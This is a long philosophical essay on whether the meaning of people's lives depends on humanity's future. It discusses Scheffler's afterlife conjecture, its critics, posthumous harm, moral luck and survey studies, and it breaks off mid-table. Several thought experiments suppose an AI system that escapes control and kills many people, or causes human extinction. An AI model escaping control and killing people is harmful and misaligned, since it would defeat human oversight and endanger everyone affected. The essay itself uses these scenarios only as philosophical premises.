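Susan Wolf's comment in the same volume is more optimistic. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports it, she agrees that the news would disorient people at first but sees no good reason why they should not eventually "snap out of it". They would still have time to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other". Unlike Scheffler, she thinks Alvy would have time and reason to do some useful homework even if the universe were to end soon after his death. She also suggests that people might find a new solidarity once they saw they were all in the same position. The regress objection relied on the claim that enough present value does not depend on later people, and Wolf says where that value might lie.

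Wolf's view of how people would first react is close to Scheffler's, so her target is the justification reading. Defenders of that reading can reply that the dispute is about whether beauty and wisdom would keep their worth without successors. Helping each other looks like the safest item on her list, because people would still feel pain and Scheffler agrees that they would want it to stop. But most help goes beyond stopping pain, as when people help their friends finish a degree, open a restaurant or learn the cello. If those activities lost their point, much of the help would too. Wolf's position therefore depends on some activities besides helping keeping their worth, and Frankfurt makes the case that they would.

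In 2017 the philosopher J. D. Gray argued that Scheffler's own scenarios may support the opposite conclusion. Gray finds it more reasonable to think that people in the infertile world would come to value different things, and that value and meaning would survive the change. The last survivors might suffer terribly from loneliness, but this shows only that people need someone to talk to. A scholar might also keep working on a problem that nobody will ever solve, because it is a good use of her mind.

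Gray makes this claim both about what people would value and about what they should value, so it applies to both the attitude reading and the justification reading. On the attitude reading, Gray and Scheffler make opposite predictions about the same imaginary world. Without evidence, their disagreement is a good reason to distrust both predictions, but it is a bigger problem for Scheffler because the rest of his case depends on his prediction.

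Johansson (2015), in *The Importance of a Good Ending*, also questions the evidence. He doubts that the asteroid scenario supports Scheffler's claim about how much later people matter to us, and suggests that Scheffler has underestimated the importance of a good ending. People may dread the asteroid because it would be a terrible way for humanity to end, just as a reader may be upset that a novel breaks off in the middle of a scene without wanting it to go on for ever. We could test this by comparing the asteroid with a gentler extinction, in which the last people finish what they can, look after one another and die peacefully in old age. If people would find that much less demoralising, they do not need the long future that Scheffler says they need.

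Even so, a good ending for humanity would come after most people have died. If that ending matters to the meaning of their lives, the meaning still depends on what happens later, though on how humanity ends rather than how long it lasts. So this line of thought revises the dependence claim without refuting it.

### Projects that would make up for the loss

Timmerman offers the most detailed argument that a life need not be worse if humanity has no future. He defines the value of a life as its meaning and well-being together. He finds it fairly uncontroversial that a project's meaning depends partly on how much it benefits people, or other beings that matter morally. He calls projects *future oriented* if they mostly benefit people who do not exist yet, as cancer research does, and *present oriented* if they aim to affect people who already exist.

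Scheffler thinks that many present-oriented projects would lose value too, because they belong to traditions that would die out. Timmerman replies with the story of Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and the guests may not photograph it and will not discuss it with anyone else. While carving, Alice learns that all humans have become infertile. The same people will still see her sculpture and enjoy it as much as she expected, so Timmerman thinks she would be mistaken to value it less. He allows that reasonable people may disagree about this, and his main argument does not depend on it.

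The main argument is that people could compensate for the value their lives would lose. Suppose a young cancer researcher reasonably expects her life to have a certain total value. When she learns of the infertility, she realises that her research will contribute less than she thought. If she can take up new projects that restore that total, the lack of a human future need not be bad for her overall. Timmerman gives several reasons to think most people could do this.

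Few people work mainly for the distant future. The most common jobs in the United States, at every level of income, serve people who are already alive. News of humanity's end would also create work, such as for therapists and people who find homes for adopted children. Altshuler points out that saving the African rhino from human destruction is futile if an asteroid is about to hit the Earth, but becomes a project with a clear end if only humans are dying out.

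People could also stop making sacrifices for posterity, for example by flying wherever they liked and building golf courses in the desert. Timmerman says this would improve their well-being without necessarily adding meaning, so it wouldn't reassure someone who is worried about meaning.

He puts most weight on the valuable work that would remain. By the figures he uses, more than a billion people live in extreme poverty, and he thinks that anyone with moderate spare income can save hundreds of lives by giving it to the right charities. A cancer researcher usually makes only a minor contribution to a cure, and if she resigned, someone equally good would probably take her place. But too few people fight poverty, so a person who joins them does good that nobody else would have done.

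This is a strong argument about how much good people could still do, but the compensation it describes comes from options they already had. To show how a loss can turn out well, Timmerman describes a family who spend years preparing to see the Louvre. It burns down the night before their visit, so they go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than the one they planned. They could have chosen that holiday all along. Likewise, the researcher could always have left her laboratory to fight poverty. She ends up no worse off because she responds to the news by doing something she had overlooked or rejected. Someone who had already chosen the best projects open to her, some of them for the benefit of later people, would have nothing better to turn to unless the disaster created it.

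Being able to take up a new project is not quite enough either. On Wolf's theory of meaning, a person has to love what she does, and a wowho has loved cancer research for twenty years may never come to love fundraising. Timmerman says that people would have to change their values and plans radically and quickly. He claims only that the lack of a future need not be bad for people, and accepts that it would be bad for those who do not take up new projects.

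Timmerman also restricts his argument to cases in which society holds together, the population starts at its present size, and most people have many years left when they hear the news. As the population falls, fewer projects remain that could make up for the loss. His argument does not cover a catastrophe without warning. A researcher who dies happily a month before the end has no chance to change course, so nothing makes up for the value her work turns out to lack. His argument is therefore directed at the justification reading. His principle that a project's meaning depends partly on whom it benefits gives the outcome reading some support, at least for people who spend their lives on future-oriented work.

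### Grief without a worse life

Timmerman does not expect the last generation to be cheerful. He thinks they would have two good reasons to lament even if nobody's life were any worse.

Imagine strong evidence that intelligent beings will soon appear on another planet and thrive there for hundreds of millions of years. They will share none of our history, but their lives will be as good as ours. Then astronomers discover that a black hole will destroy the planet before they appear. The loss would harm nobody on Earth, but indifference to it would seem callous. Timmerman concludes that it is fitting to lament when the world turns out to contain far less good than we reasonably expected, as it would if humanity ended.

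His other reason is more personal. Many people choose jobs, homes and partners partly because they want children. If everyone became infertile, the sacrifices they made in those choices would have been for nothing, and they would lose something central to who they are. They might still live equally good lives of another sort. He compares them with a person who can survive a fatal disease only by taking a cure that wipes out her memories and changes her character. She may have sixty happy years ahead, but she can still reasonably regret what she will lose.

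These cases weaken Scheffler's evidence. If Timmerman is right, horror at doomsday could be appropriate even if present activities did not depend on a human future, so the fact that it is appropriate cannot show that they do. Scheffler can answer that he also predicts people would lose confidence in cancer research and scholarship in particular, which grief for the world does not explain. But grieving people often lose interest in everything for a while, so grief might explain this loss too, and people might recover from it, as Wolf suggests.

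Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, offers a defence that avoids part of the dispute. He takes Scheffler to hold that meaning depends on *contributing* to the good of later people. He notes that many commentators think benefiting oneself or people one already loves would be enough. Metz thinks that what matters is our *attachment* to humanity's future. Attachments do not transfer as easily as contributions. A father whose daughter dies cannot make up the loss by doing equal good for another child. If people are attached to humanity in something like this way, work on poverty, however valuable, will not replace what they would lose if humanity ended. But this defence covers only people who have the attachment, and some may not.

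### Living on hope

People face a risk that humanity will end, but the arguments about doomsday assume they know it will. Leboeuf (2021), in *Fearing the Future*, agrees with Scheffler that many people find meaning in what they hope to pass on to later generations. She asks how such people should live when the future is in danger and the outcome is uncertain. Writing about climate change, she finds an answer in "Is Life Worth Living?", an 1895 address by the American philosopher William James.

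James was speaking to educated people who had concluded from science that the world was meaningless. He described someone who has to leap across a chasm and is likely to miss his landing if he deliberates, so he does better to trust himself and jump. James thought life was similar: "Believe that life is worth living, and your belief will help create the fact."

In "The Will to Believe", a lecture he gave the following year, James limited this permission to believe to what he called *genuine options*. Both sides of the choice must have some real appeal, the choice must be unavoidable, and it must make a large difference to a person's life. The intellect must also be unable to settle the question. James's own hope was religious. He thought that human suffering might serve some wider order that people cannot see, just as the suffering of a dog in a medical experiment may save lives though the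 dog cannot know it.

Leboeuf thinks that people who do not share this hope can still accept the rest of his answer. Life might lose its meaning for the last generations on Earth, but whether we are among them is only a "maybe", and it is partly up to us. He concludes that people should stop debating whether life is worth living on a warming planet and work to make it worth living.

Leboeuf takes a middle position. She accepts the attitude reading and allows that despair might be justified if the end were certain, but she denies that it is justified now. Her view also addresses how a ten per cent chance of extinction should affect people's confidence in their work. As long as the outcome is open and they can influence it, the danger gives them a reason to act rather than give up.

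The answer works best where effort makes a difference. Confidence helps someone jump a chasm, but it does not deflect an asteroid that nobody can reach. Climate change is more like the chasm because people are causing it and can do something about it, although one person's confidence contributes very little. Confidence can also be dangerous, because a jumper who is certain of success may not check how wide the gap is, and someone who is certain that humanity will survive has less reason to work for its survival. Leboeuf avoids this problem by asking people for effort rather than certainty.

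On the outcome reading, hope does not protect the meaning of a person's work. If humanity dies out despite everyone's efforts, the hopeful researcher's work has failed as completely as the despairing researcher's. But Leboeuf offers a second source of meaning. She thinks people have a duty to relieve avoidable suffering, for instance by helping victims of hurricanes that climate change has made worse, and that fulfilling this duty connects a person with something larger than her own life. Nothing that happens later can undo this help. So if humanity does die out, her view relies, like Wolf's and Timmerman's, on the needs of people who are alive now.

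### Whether meaning favours people near us

Wolf and Timmerman argue that a life can be meaningful without future generations. In his 2025 chapter *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener argues that a meaningful life should in any case not revolve around people in the very distant future. He opposes the view that we should typically do whatever has the best expected effects over the very long term, and treat effects on the next century or so as little more than tie-breakers. This view is stronger than longtermism as most people understand it.

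Riedener begins with a choice for the United States, which could help Ukraine defend itself and house its refugees, or spend money on making AI safer. Suppose the long-term future could contain a septillion people, which is a one followed by 24 zeros. An action with a one in a billion chance of affecting them all would affect a quadrillion people on average. In that comparison, the 43 million people of Ukraine hardly count. The argument assumes, among other things, that someone living a million years from now should matter to us as much as someone alive today, and Riedener rejects this assumption.

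Riedener does not say that distance in time matters in itself, though even a small discount for distance would defeat the argument. If each year's delay reduced a benefit's importance by 0.01 per cent, present interests would count more than 10<sup>43</sup> times as much as interests a million years away. But suppose the universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and then carried on, without anyone noticing. You would have no less reason today to buy your partner a present for tomorrow. Riedener also considers closer ties, such as kinship and gratitude. These may give people stronger duties to their contemporaries, but everyone also has considerable duties to strangers, and a quadrillion strangers would still outweigh almost anything.

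In his own argument, he assumes that a good life consists at least partly of objective goods, such as friendship, achievement and virtue, and that these are good for people not only because they bring pleasure. He also assumes that life in the far future will be radically different from ours, in ways we cannot predict and can influence only very indirectly. For example, people might be able to sense magnetic fields and enjoy "schmusic", in which performers move magnets of different sizes around the audience.

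The argument from authenticity starts with Leah, a Zen teacher in Melbourne who took up Zen through a former partner. She finds meditation tedious and is not sure she understands the philosophy. Her real love is modern dance. Something is wrong with her life, and Riedener thinks the problem is that she has organised it around a value she does not genuinely appreciate. People who work for the welfare of the far future are in a similar position. They would probably find schmusic baffling, and they cannot even name most of the goods they are trying to promote. They can only want later people to live well, whatever that turns out to involve. A donor to Oxfam does not know exactly whom she will help either, but she knows the sort of thing that makes their lives good, because it makes her own life good too.

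The argument from meaning starts with the case of Egan, who donates to a sperm bank in Buenos Aires. Djamila uses the donation to have a daughter, Imani, and brings her up alone with great love and care. When Imani is fifty she finds Egan, who is delighted and declares that her happy life adds as much meaning to his life as to Djamila's. This seems wrong, but it is hard to say why. Both of them caused Imani to exist, and Egan might even have had good statistics on how the bank's children turn out, so that he could expect her life to go well. Djamila's greater influence on Imani does not explain the difference, because Egan could also have affected her deeply by accident. He might once have hailed a taxi that would otherwise have run her over, and dismissed an employee who went on to give her the job of her life.

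Riedener concludes that the good a person does adds meaning to her life to the extent that it is a *manifestation* of her, an expression of her values, talents or character. Imani's devotion to the accordion and her concern for the environment express the way Djamila raised her, but almost nothing about Egan. Someone who pays for AI safety research today may help to make a marvellous life possible in a million years, but her relation to that life is much more like Egan's to Imani's than like Djamila's. Countless other causes will come in between, and she has no idea what will be good about that life. Claiming that it adds as much meaning to her own life as the life of someone she helps today would be like saying that our enjoyment of classical music adds as much meaning to a Neanderthal's life as the warmth she gave her own children.

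The same account applies to harm. If Imani were miserable because of her mother's carelessness, that would take more meaning from Djamila's life than from Egan's. Applied to Nyholm's examples, the account would limit anti-meaning in a way his own does not. If an engineer ignores warnings about a dangerous system and it causes a disaster ten years later, what she did expresses her character. The traveller who asks a chatbot to plan her holiday expresses much less of herself in the resulting carbon emissions, and still less in any flood they contribute to in ten thousand years.

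### How much the argument proves

Riedener expects the objection that this is self-indulgent, since people in need do not care how authentic their benefactors feel. He replies with the example of Kaya, a gifted Eritrean politician who wants to improve her country's schools. She could do slightly more good as a consultant who donates her salary to improve conditions on Chinese factory farms, but she has no connection with China and finds consulting appalling. If she stays in politics, she may be thinking about Eritrean children rather than the meaning of her own life. The reply is convincing in Kaya's case because the difference in good is small, as Riedener stipulates, but it is much less convincing when the difference is a quadrillion lives.

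For those cases he relies on an argument about a person's life as a whole. If concern for the far future determined which job Kaya took, how she voted, and even whether she kept her promises, she would be alienated from everything she can understand or directly affect. Riedener thinks that she cannot be morally required to live this way, however many future people are at stake, and that it is not the life she has most reason to live. But most people never do anything for the sake of the far future, and their lives would not become inauthentic if they did a good deal for it. He therefore concedes that we should plausibly do much more for the far future than we do now, and that the United States should spend more on AI safety while also helping Ukraine. His arguments are compatible with the milder kind of longtermism, on which the long-term future is one key priority among others.

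A longtermist who wants more than this can reject either of Riedener's assumptions. If pleasure is all that makes a life good, we know what we want for people in a million years, however strange their pleasures may be. The same is true if a good life consists in getting what one wants. Riedener concedes the point about pleasure. But a longtermist who replies this way has to say that a lifetime in Nozick's experience machine could be as good for a person as a life with real friends. The reply also answers the argument from authenticity better than the argument from meaning, because the donor would still be one remote cause among very many.

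The assumption about unknown differences is also open to doubt. The people who painted the caves at Lascaux could not have imagined cinema, but they knew what it was to make pictures and have friends. Perhaps we can care about art and friendship in the far future under those general descriptions. Riedener disagrees, because someone who finds Arnold Schönberg's music unnerving but promotes it just because it is art seems inauthentic to him. But suppose a woman who cannot stand Schönberg pays for a scholarship that lets young composers study his music. She may care a great deal about young people having the chance to do what they love, and that concern is authentic. Riedener's argument succeeds only if caring about people requires appreciating the particular things that are good for them, and ordinary generosity often doesn't require that.

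His examples are also nearly all of unfamiliar *goods*, and suffering is probably easier to recognise. A person who wants to prevent torture in the far future does not need to know about schmusic, so the argument from authenticity has little force against her.

It is also uncertain whether the future will be so strange. Riedener considers a one in ten thousand chance that our descendants will live largely as we do. If there will be a quadrillion of them, the expected number whose lives we could understand is 100 billion, which is still more than everyone alive today. He replies that this chance may be too high over hundreds of thousands of years, and that longtermists who rely on it would have to stop advertising how unimaginably good the future could be. The argument from meaning would still hold in any case, because forces outside our control would still shape those lives.

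*Longtermism, authenticity, and where the burden should fall*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that authenticity and meaning limit what individuals must do, but proposes that universities, governments and foundations should take on the heaviest duties to the far future. Institutions can plan over long periods, and they have no inner lives to be alienated from. This proposal exposes a gap in Riedener's argument. His opening example is about what the United States should do, but his reasons concern people's lives, and a state has no life that could be more or less meaningful. He could answer that a state acts through officials and taxpayers, who do have such lives. But a tax official who spends a small part of the budget on the far future would not become like Leah.

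Riedener's definitions also limit his argument. He uses "contemporaries" for people who live now or within the next couple of hundred years, and "far-future people" for those who live ten thousand years from now or later. The cancer researcher's patients sixty years after her death are therefore contemporaries, and he does not dispute the meaning she finds in working for them. Nor does he dispute the meaning an engineer finds in trying to prevent an AI disaster this century for the sake of the people it would kill. If working for people near us in time gives a life more meaning, the engineer's work has that advantage too.

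## Whether later events can change the meaning of earlier lives

An engineer who works to prevent an AI disaster may die before anyone knows whether she succeeded. On the outcome reading, the meaning of her life still depends partly on what happens after her death. Many people find this hard to accept, because later events can't change anything she did or felt.

### How an event can bear on a finished life

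Philosophers have long discussed the similar puzzle of whether anything can harm the dead. Hauskeller (2017) imagines that he has spent his life writing a book that later generations would have hailed as a masterwork, but the book is destroyed shortly after his death, before anyone can read it. He seems to have lost something, but he no longer exists when the book is destroyed, so it is unclear who suffers the loss.

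George Pitcher argued in "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984) that if an author's book is destroyed after his death, the victim is the author as he was when alive. Joel Feinberg defended the same view. While the author was writing, he had an interest in people reading the book, and its destruction defeats that interest.

Pitcher's answer does not require the present to act on the past, though it can sound that way. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* compares such an effect to reaching back through the decades to punch one's great-grandfather on the nose. Suppose a woman gives birth in 1920 to a boy who becomes prime minister in 1970. From then on, people can truly say that in 1920 she gave birth to a future prime minister. His election makes this description of the birth true without changing the birth itself. In the same way, the loss of the book makes it true that the author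 was all along writing something nobody would read.

A more serious objection is that countless later events make something true of a finished life, and most of them make the life neither better nor worse. If a comet passes the Earth on the prime minister's hundredth birthday, it becomes true that his mother gave birth exactly a century before a comet passed, but her life is no better for it. So Pitcher still has to explain why some of these truths matter. Some philosophers think that none of them do, because only a change in a person's own condition can harm that person. According to the Prindle Institute, Pitcher wants to drop the assumption that a harm must make its victim worse off, but a critic may wonder what "harm" would then mean.

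Feinberg's reply uses a victim who is still alive. Someone spreads lies about him among people whose good opinion he values, and he never finds out. If the lies harm him anyway, a harm need not affect a person's experience, and the fact that the dead experience nothing is a weaker reason to think they can't be harmed. A critic can resist this argument only by saying that slander does no harm until the victim discovers it or suffers from its effects.

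The dispute matters less for meaning than for welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the reception of Van Gogh's paintings as an example of how a life can seem to gain meaning after death, whereas well-being seems to belong only to the living. Someone can therefore believe that Van Gogh's later fame made his life more meaningful but did not make him better off.

Kauppinen, in *Meaningfulness and Time*, counts meaning as part of what makes a life good for the person who lives it, so he cannot neatly separate the two. He accepts that events after death can change a life's meaning. His argument starts from cases within a single life, such as David Velleman's example of a failed first marriage that turns out to have been worth something because it teaches someone how to make the second one work. Velleman denies that the later success changes how well the person was doing during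 the first marriage. Kauppinen disagrees, and thinks Dostoevsky would have been doing worse during his miserable early years if they had produced nothing better than *The Da Vinci Code*.

If events later in a person's lifetime can change what their earlier years amounted to, it would be odd for this to stop at death, especially when the person's aim was always to achieve something afterwards, as the cancer researcher's was. This also suggests that a later event matters when it completes or defeats something the person was trying to do, which would answer the objection about the comet.

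### What fixes the meaning of an act

A further question is how much later events count. Suppose an engineer plays an essential part in building an AI system that designs medicines. The system has a 95 per cent chance of leading to treatments that save ten million lives, and a 5 per cent chance of escaping control and killing a hundred million people. She knows the odds, works hard and wants only to cure the sick. She dies before anyone knows the outcome. Ten years later, the treatments arrive in one version of the story and the disaster happens in the other.

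Nyholm assumes that meaning depends on an act's *actual results*. On that assumption, her work is extremely meaningful in one version and at least partly anti-meaningful in the other. The work of the engineers behind the Soviet warning system would likewise have been anti-meaningful if Petrov had reported the false alarm and a nuclear war had followed. Ben Bramble's consequentialism about meaning is a purer view of this kind. It holds that a life has meaning if the world is better in some way because the person lived. Nyholm thinks there is something right about Bramble's theory but does not commit to it. *Consequentialism, Welfarism, and Meaning in Life* (Stevenson, 2024) defends a narrower version, on which a life gains meaning only by promoting or protecting the well-being of others.

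Persson and Savulescu (2019), in *The Meaning of Life, Equality and Eternity*, object that good results can come about by accident. They imagine a man idling in a coffee shop who feels he is wasting his time but whose presence, unknown to him, scares off a robber. They also imagine a snail that crawls into a terrorist's bomb and jams it, saving 100,000 spectators in a stadium. The snail has saved more lives than most doctors ever will, but they deny that its life has any meaning for it. Someone who thinks only results matter could answer that snails cannot have meaningful lives, but that answer does not cover the man in the coffee shop, who can.

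Persson and Savulescu therefore hold that meaning comes from *intended results*. A person must achieve the good she intends without doing greater harm along the way, even by accident. If she tries to rescue someone and achieves nothing of value, they call her action a waste of time and energy. So the engineer's work has a great deal of meaning if the treatments arrive, and none if the disaster happens. Even then, it does not have *bad* meaning, which they think comes from bad intentions. Many people who find Nyholm's verdict on the engineer too harsh may find this one about right.

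But Persson and Savulescu apply their test to whole lives as well as single activities. They hold that a life has meaning only if the person spends it intentionally producing more good than harm. Taken literally, this implies that a hundred million accidental deaths would cancel the meaning of everything else the engineer did, including bringing up her children. What she knew about the risk also makes no difference under the test. She accepted a 5 per cent risk of disaster, but her work would be just as meaningless as that of an engineer who had excellent grounds to think there was no risk, because neither intended the disaster.

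The engineer's knowledge becomes central if meaning depends on the *results to be expected at the time*, with each possible result weighted by its probability. Her system has a 95 per cent chance of saving ten million lives and a 5 per cent chance of causing a hundred million deaths. The expected result is 9.5 million lives saved and 5 million lost, a net saving of 4.5 million. Her work is therefore equally meaningful in both versions of the story.

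This calculation depends heavily on the size of the possible disaster. If it would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people, the expected loss is 400 million lives. Her work would then fail the test even in the version where nobody dies and ten million patients recover. The gains and losses balance if the disaster would kill 190 million people.

One problem for this account is that it implies the love of millions of people for Van Gogh's paintings adds nothing to the meaning of his life, because he had little reason to expect it. The account also treats a rescuer who saves a drowning man exactly like one who had the same chance of success but arrived too late. Kauppinen's work suggests a way to keep part of the account. He thinks that whether people's lives are meaningful now depends partly on whether they have any hope of reaching their goals, but that the meaning of a whole life,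 looking back, depends on whether they reached them. The engineer's job could have been meaningful every day she went to work, even if a later disaster made her life as a whole less meaningful.

Kauppinen judges an act by its place in a larger story, meaning the actual course of a life and its effects rather than anyone's account of it. A project adds more meaning when its goal is valuable, the person has made that goal her own, the work stretches her abilities, nobody else could easily take her place, and she succeeds. It adds still more if later parts of her life build on it and its value outlasts her. His main example is Martin Luther King's leadership of the Montgomery bus boycott in 1955 and 1956. He thinks this period of King's life would have been less meaningful if the boycott had failed. He also asks whether we would think King's life as meaningful as we do now if his campaigns eventually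 proved catastrophic for African Americans.

By this standard, the engineer's work would be close to ideal if the treatments arrived. If the disaster came, her work would lose much of its meaning but perhaps not all, since she still worked hard and skilfully for a worthwhile goal. Kauppinen allows for such failures in his example of Joan, a doctor who starts a clinic for the poor in Africa. The clinic makes its village prosperous, but the prosperity attracts soldiers, who kill the staff and patients. Joan ends up in a dull, badly paid job treating traumatised refugees. Kauppinen compares her with James, a night janitor who finds ten million dollars and spends the next decade enjoying Manhattan's nightlife. He stipulates that the two lives contain equal happiness, and judges Joan's the better life to have lived because it is more meaningful.

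Part of his reason is that what Joan went through helps her care for the refugees. The engineer can't make use of her failure in this way, because she is dead when the disaster comes. But Kauppinen would not say that her work had been worse than meaningless. He calls even Hitler's life only meaningless, whereas Landau gave it a score below zero.

### Whether luck is a defect

If meaning depends on actual results, on success in doing the good one intends, or on how the story turns out, then how meaningful the engineer's work was depends on luck, because she does the same things for the same reasons in both versions. The account based on expected results removes this kind of luck, though she would still be lucky to have had the talent and the opportunity.

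Kauppinen does not consider this a fault in his theory. People with ambitious goals take risks, and he thinks no theory of a good life should imply that we alone control how our lives go. Persson and Savulescu are less comfortable with it. They describe someone who gives up immediate rewards for a long-term goal and then fails because of an accident, crime or disease that he could not have foreseen. His life is less meaningful as a result, though he did not choose that. They consider such inequalities morally unjustifiable and think people should reduce them where they can.

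It may be unfair that meaning depends on luck, but that doesn't make the theory false. Happiness also depends on luck, and nobody concludes that people in pain must be as happy as everyone else. Luck would be a problem for the theory if meaning measured how much praise or blame a person deserved, but meaning differs from moral goodness. An engineer who takes a reckless gamble is still reckless if it succeeds. Someone who feels that her life must be equally meaningful whether the gamble succeeds or fails may be thinking of her character, which is the same in both cases.

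Luck does make meaning a poor guide to what she should do. She cannot know the result when she decides, so even on Nyholm's assumption she can only weigh a 95 per cent chance that her work will be very meaningful against a 5 per cent chance that it will be anti-meaningful. There is probably a limit to how much anti-meaning one life can contain. If so, the gamble might look attractive from the perspective of her own life even if the disaster would kill eight billion people, who have no reason to accept that calculation.

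Kauppinen also argues that if later success can make earlier years more valuable, it may sometimes be rational to carry on because of the money and effort one has already put in. Economists usually say that money and effort that cannot be recovered should not influence a decision. But someone who has studied philosophy for twelve years might reasonably choose to be a philosopher rather than have a slightly more satisfying life as a lifeguard, since the twelve years would otherwise go to waste. An engineer who had spent twelve years on a dangerous AI system would have the same kind of reason to finish it. However, her reason counts for very little against the risk to other people, whereas the philosopher gives up only some of her own satisfaction.

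### Sudden and foreseen extinction

An AI catastrophe would also affect the lives of people who had no part in causing it. Its effect on the meaning of their lives could depend on whether they foresaw it.

Suppose an AI system kills everyone within a few hours, without warning, so nobody has time to lose heart. On the attitude reading, this removes no meaning, because the potter, the teacher and the cancer researcher found their work worthwhile until the last morning. Their confidence was also justified by the evidence they had.

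On the outcome reading, the same event may reduce the meaning of every life that was building towards a future. The researcher's results never reach a patient. A teacher's pupils never use what they have learned, and the parents of a ten-year-old have been preparing her for an adult life she will not have. The lives of some people who died earlier also lose some meaning, if others were still carrying on their work. A defender of the outcome reading has to reject the account based on expected results to reach this conclusion, since nobody expected the extinction.

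The loss would be far from total. Van Gogh has already had more than a century of admirers, and surgeons have already cured patients. Persson and Savulescu point out that people who learn in old age that they have failed in their main aim may feel that their whole lives were a waste, and tend to forget how long they were happily absorbed in the work and how much joy they gave their families and friends. A philosopher considering human extinction could make the same mistake about everyone's lives.

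Suppose people learn that AI systems will cause human extinction in forty years and that nobody can prevent it. If Scheffler's conjecture is right, many people will lose confidence in what they do, and a child born that year will grow up entirely among adults who have lost it. Yet on the outcome reading, people with this warning may lose less than people who had none, because they can change their plans. The researcher can leave a project that needs sixty years for one that needs ten. Timmerman's argument that new projects could make up for the loss applies here but not to a sudden extinction. Work already done for the more distant future would fail in both cases.

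| | Sudden extinction without warning | Extinction foreseen for forty years |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude reading | Nobody loses heart, so no meaning is lost | Many people may find their activities less worthwhile for decades |
| Justification reading, judged by people's evidence | People were right to be confident | People are right to lose confidence in work that needs more than forty years |
| Outcome reading | Unfinished work for the future fails, and nobody could have chosen differently | Some of that work fails, but people can turn to projects that will succeed in time |

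The foreseen extinction is therefore worse on the attitude reading, while the sudden one may be worse on the outcome reading. A warning that comes too late to prevent anything can only make people's lives less meaningful on the attitude reading, but on the outcome reading it gives them forty years to spend on things that can still succeed. How bad the foreseen extinction would be also depends on how long people despair. If Wolf is right that they would eventually recover, most of those forty years might be nearly as meaningful to them as any others.

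## What studies of people's attitudes show

Whether people would despair at the news of extinction, and for how long, are psychological questions that Scheffler and most of his critics answered by guesswork. Psychologists have since collected some evidence on the afterlife conjecture, but it can support or weaken only the attitude reading, because surveys cannot show that a reaction is justified.

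### Concern for later generations and a sense of meaning

If people draw meaning from the human future, those who care most about later generations might find their lives more meaningful. *The Motivation to Protect Future Generations as a Source of Meaning* (Manalili, Law and colleagues, 2025) reports three online studies of 1,940 Americans that looked for this pattern. An earlier preprint of the same title reported seven studies of 3,316 people, with similar conclusions.

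In the first published study, 398 people rated how meaningful their lives felt. They also rated statements expressing a wish to contribute, such as "I want my life to impact others in a positive way", and a wish to be remembered, such as "I don't want my life to be forgotten". A sense of meaning had a correlation of 0.31 with the wish to contribute and 0.25 with the wish to be remembered, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People who have one wish usually have the other, so the researchers tested the two together, and only the wish to contribute still predicted a sense of meaning, life satisfaction and flourishing. This counts a little against Morgenthau's idea that people look to posterity as a substitute for immortality, although in the second study both wishes predicted a sense of meaning.

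But the statement about having a positive impact does not mention later generations. A nurse who has never thought about the next century could strongly agree with it. The result therefore fits Wolf's theory, on which a worthwhile project can benefit anyone, at least as well as Scheffler's.

The other two studies measured concern for later people directly. Participants rated each of seven statements for people living 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 years from now. The researchers picked out those who scored at least 75 out of 100 for the nearest date and no lower for the others. About a quarter of participants met this standard.

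In the second study, of 760 people, the concerned group felt that their lives were more meaningful by 0.25 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). At that difference, a random member of the concerned group would score higher than a random member of the other group about 57% of the time. In the third study, of 782 people, the difference was only 0.07, which could easily be due to chance. The concerned group reported more purpose in both studies (by 0.37 and 0.18) and a stronger sense that their lives mattered (by 0.39 and 0.22), but they were no more satisfied with their lives.

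The wish to contribute accounted for most of the link between concern for later people and a sense of meaning in life. People with this concern had a stronger wish to contribute, and people with a stronger wish felt that their lives were more meaningful. Once the researchers controlled for this wish and the other motives they measured, concern for later people had no clear link of its own to a sense of meaning. This is compatible with Riedener's claim that helping very distant people adds little meaning to a life, though his claim is about meaning itself, not the feeling of it.

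Manalili and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations do not establish the direction of causation. People who already find their lives meaningful may be freer to think about posterity. The studies also share the gap that Greaves found in Scheffler's argument, because they compare people who care more about later generations with people who care less, but no participant had to imagine that there would be no later generations. In that situation, the people who care most might lose the most meaning from their lives.

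Researchers could test the direction of influence between concern for later people and a sense of meaning in life, because that concern can be changed. In *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations* (2024), Syropoulos, Law and Young showed some participants ten minutes of a lecture by the philosopher William MacAskill. Agreement with longtermism rose by 0.43 standard deviations in a study of 1,033 people and by 0.21 in a study of 969. In the second study, viewers also promised more of a ten-dollar prize they might win to a charity for the long-term future. The comparison group had filled in a personality questionnaire instead, so some viewers may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Still, a researcher could show people the lecture and ask some weeks later whether their lives felt more meaningful.

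Manalili and colleagues expected concerned people to be less anxious and depressed, but they found no clear difference in their second study, the only one to compare the two groups on this. They suggest that caring about the future can both give people a purpose and weigh on them. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues found a similar mixture in *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change*. People with high concern felt guilty, angry, sorrowful and isolated, but they also felt hopeful and were less inclined to cope by avoiding the problem. This resembles the attitude Leboeuf recommends.

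### How bad people think extinction would be

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 183 Americans for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* and found that 78 per cent thought human extinction would be bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked two American samples and one Chinese sample about extinction within the next hundred years for *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*. Between 66 and 70 per cent called it bad, 7 to 9 per cent called it good, and the rest, between a fifth and just over a quarter, said it would be neither. Scheffler thought few people would be indifferent to doomsday. These figures suggest he was too confident, although some people may have answered "neither" after weighing the good against the bad.

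Coleman and colleagues also gave Americans a list of reasons extinction might be bad. Participants gave the most weight to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die. The first is close to Knutzen's concern about unfinished business.

Schubert and colleagues then used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those people whether the first step down or the second was greater. The first step adds far more deaths, so people who mainly mind the deaths should choose it, while those who mainly mind the loss of humanity's future should choose the second, because only that step removes it.

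The researchers randomly divided 1,251 British people among five versions of the question, and then did the same with 855 Americans.

| Version of the question | British people who chose the second step | Americans who chose the second step |
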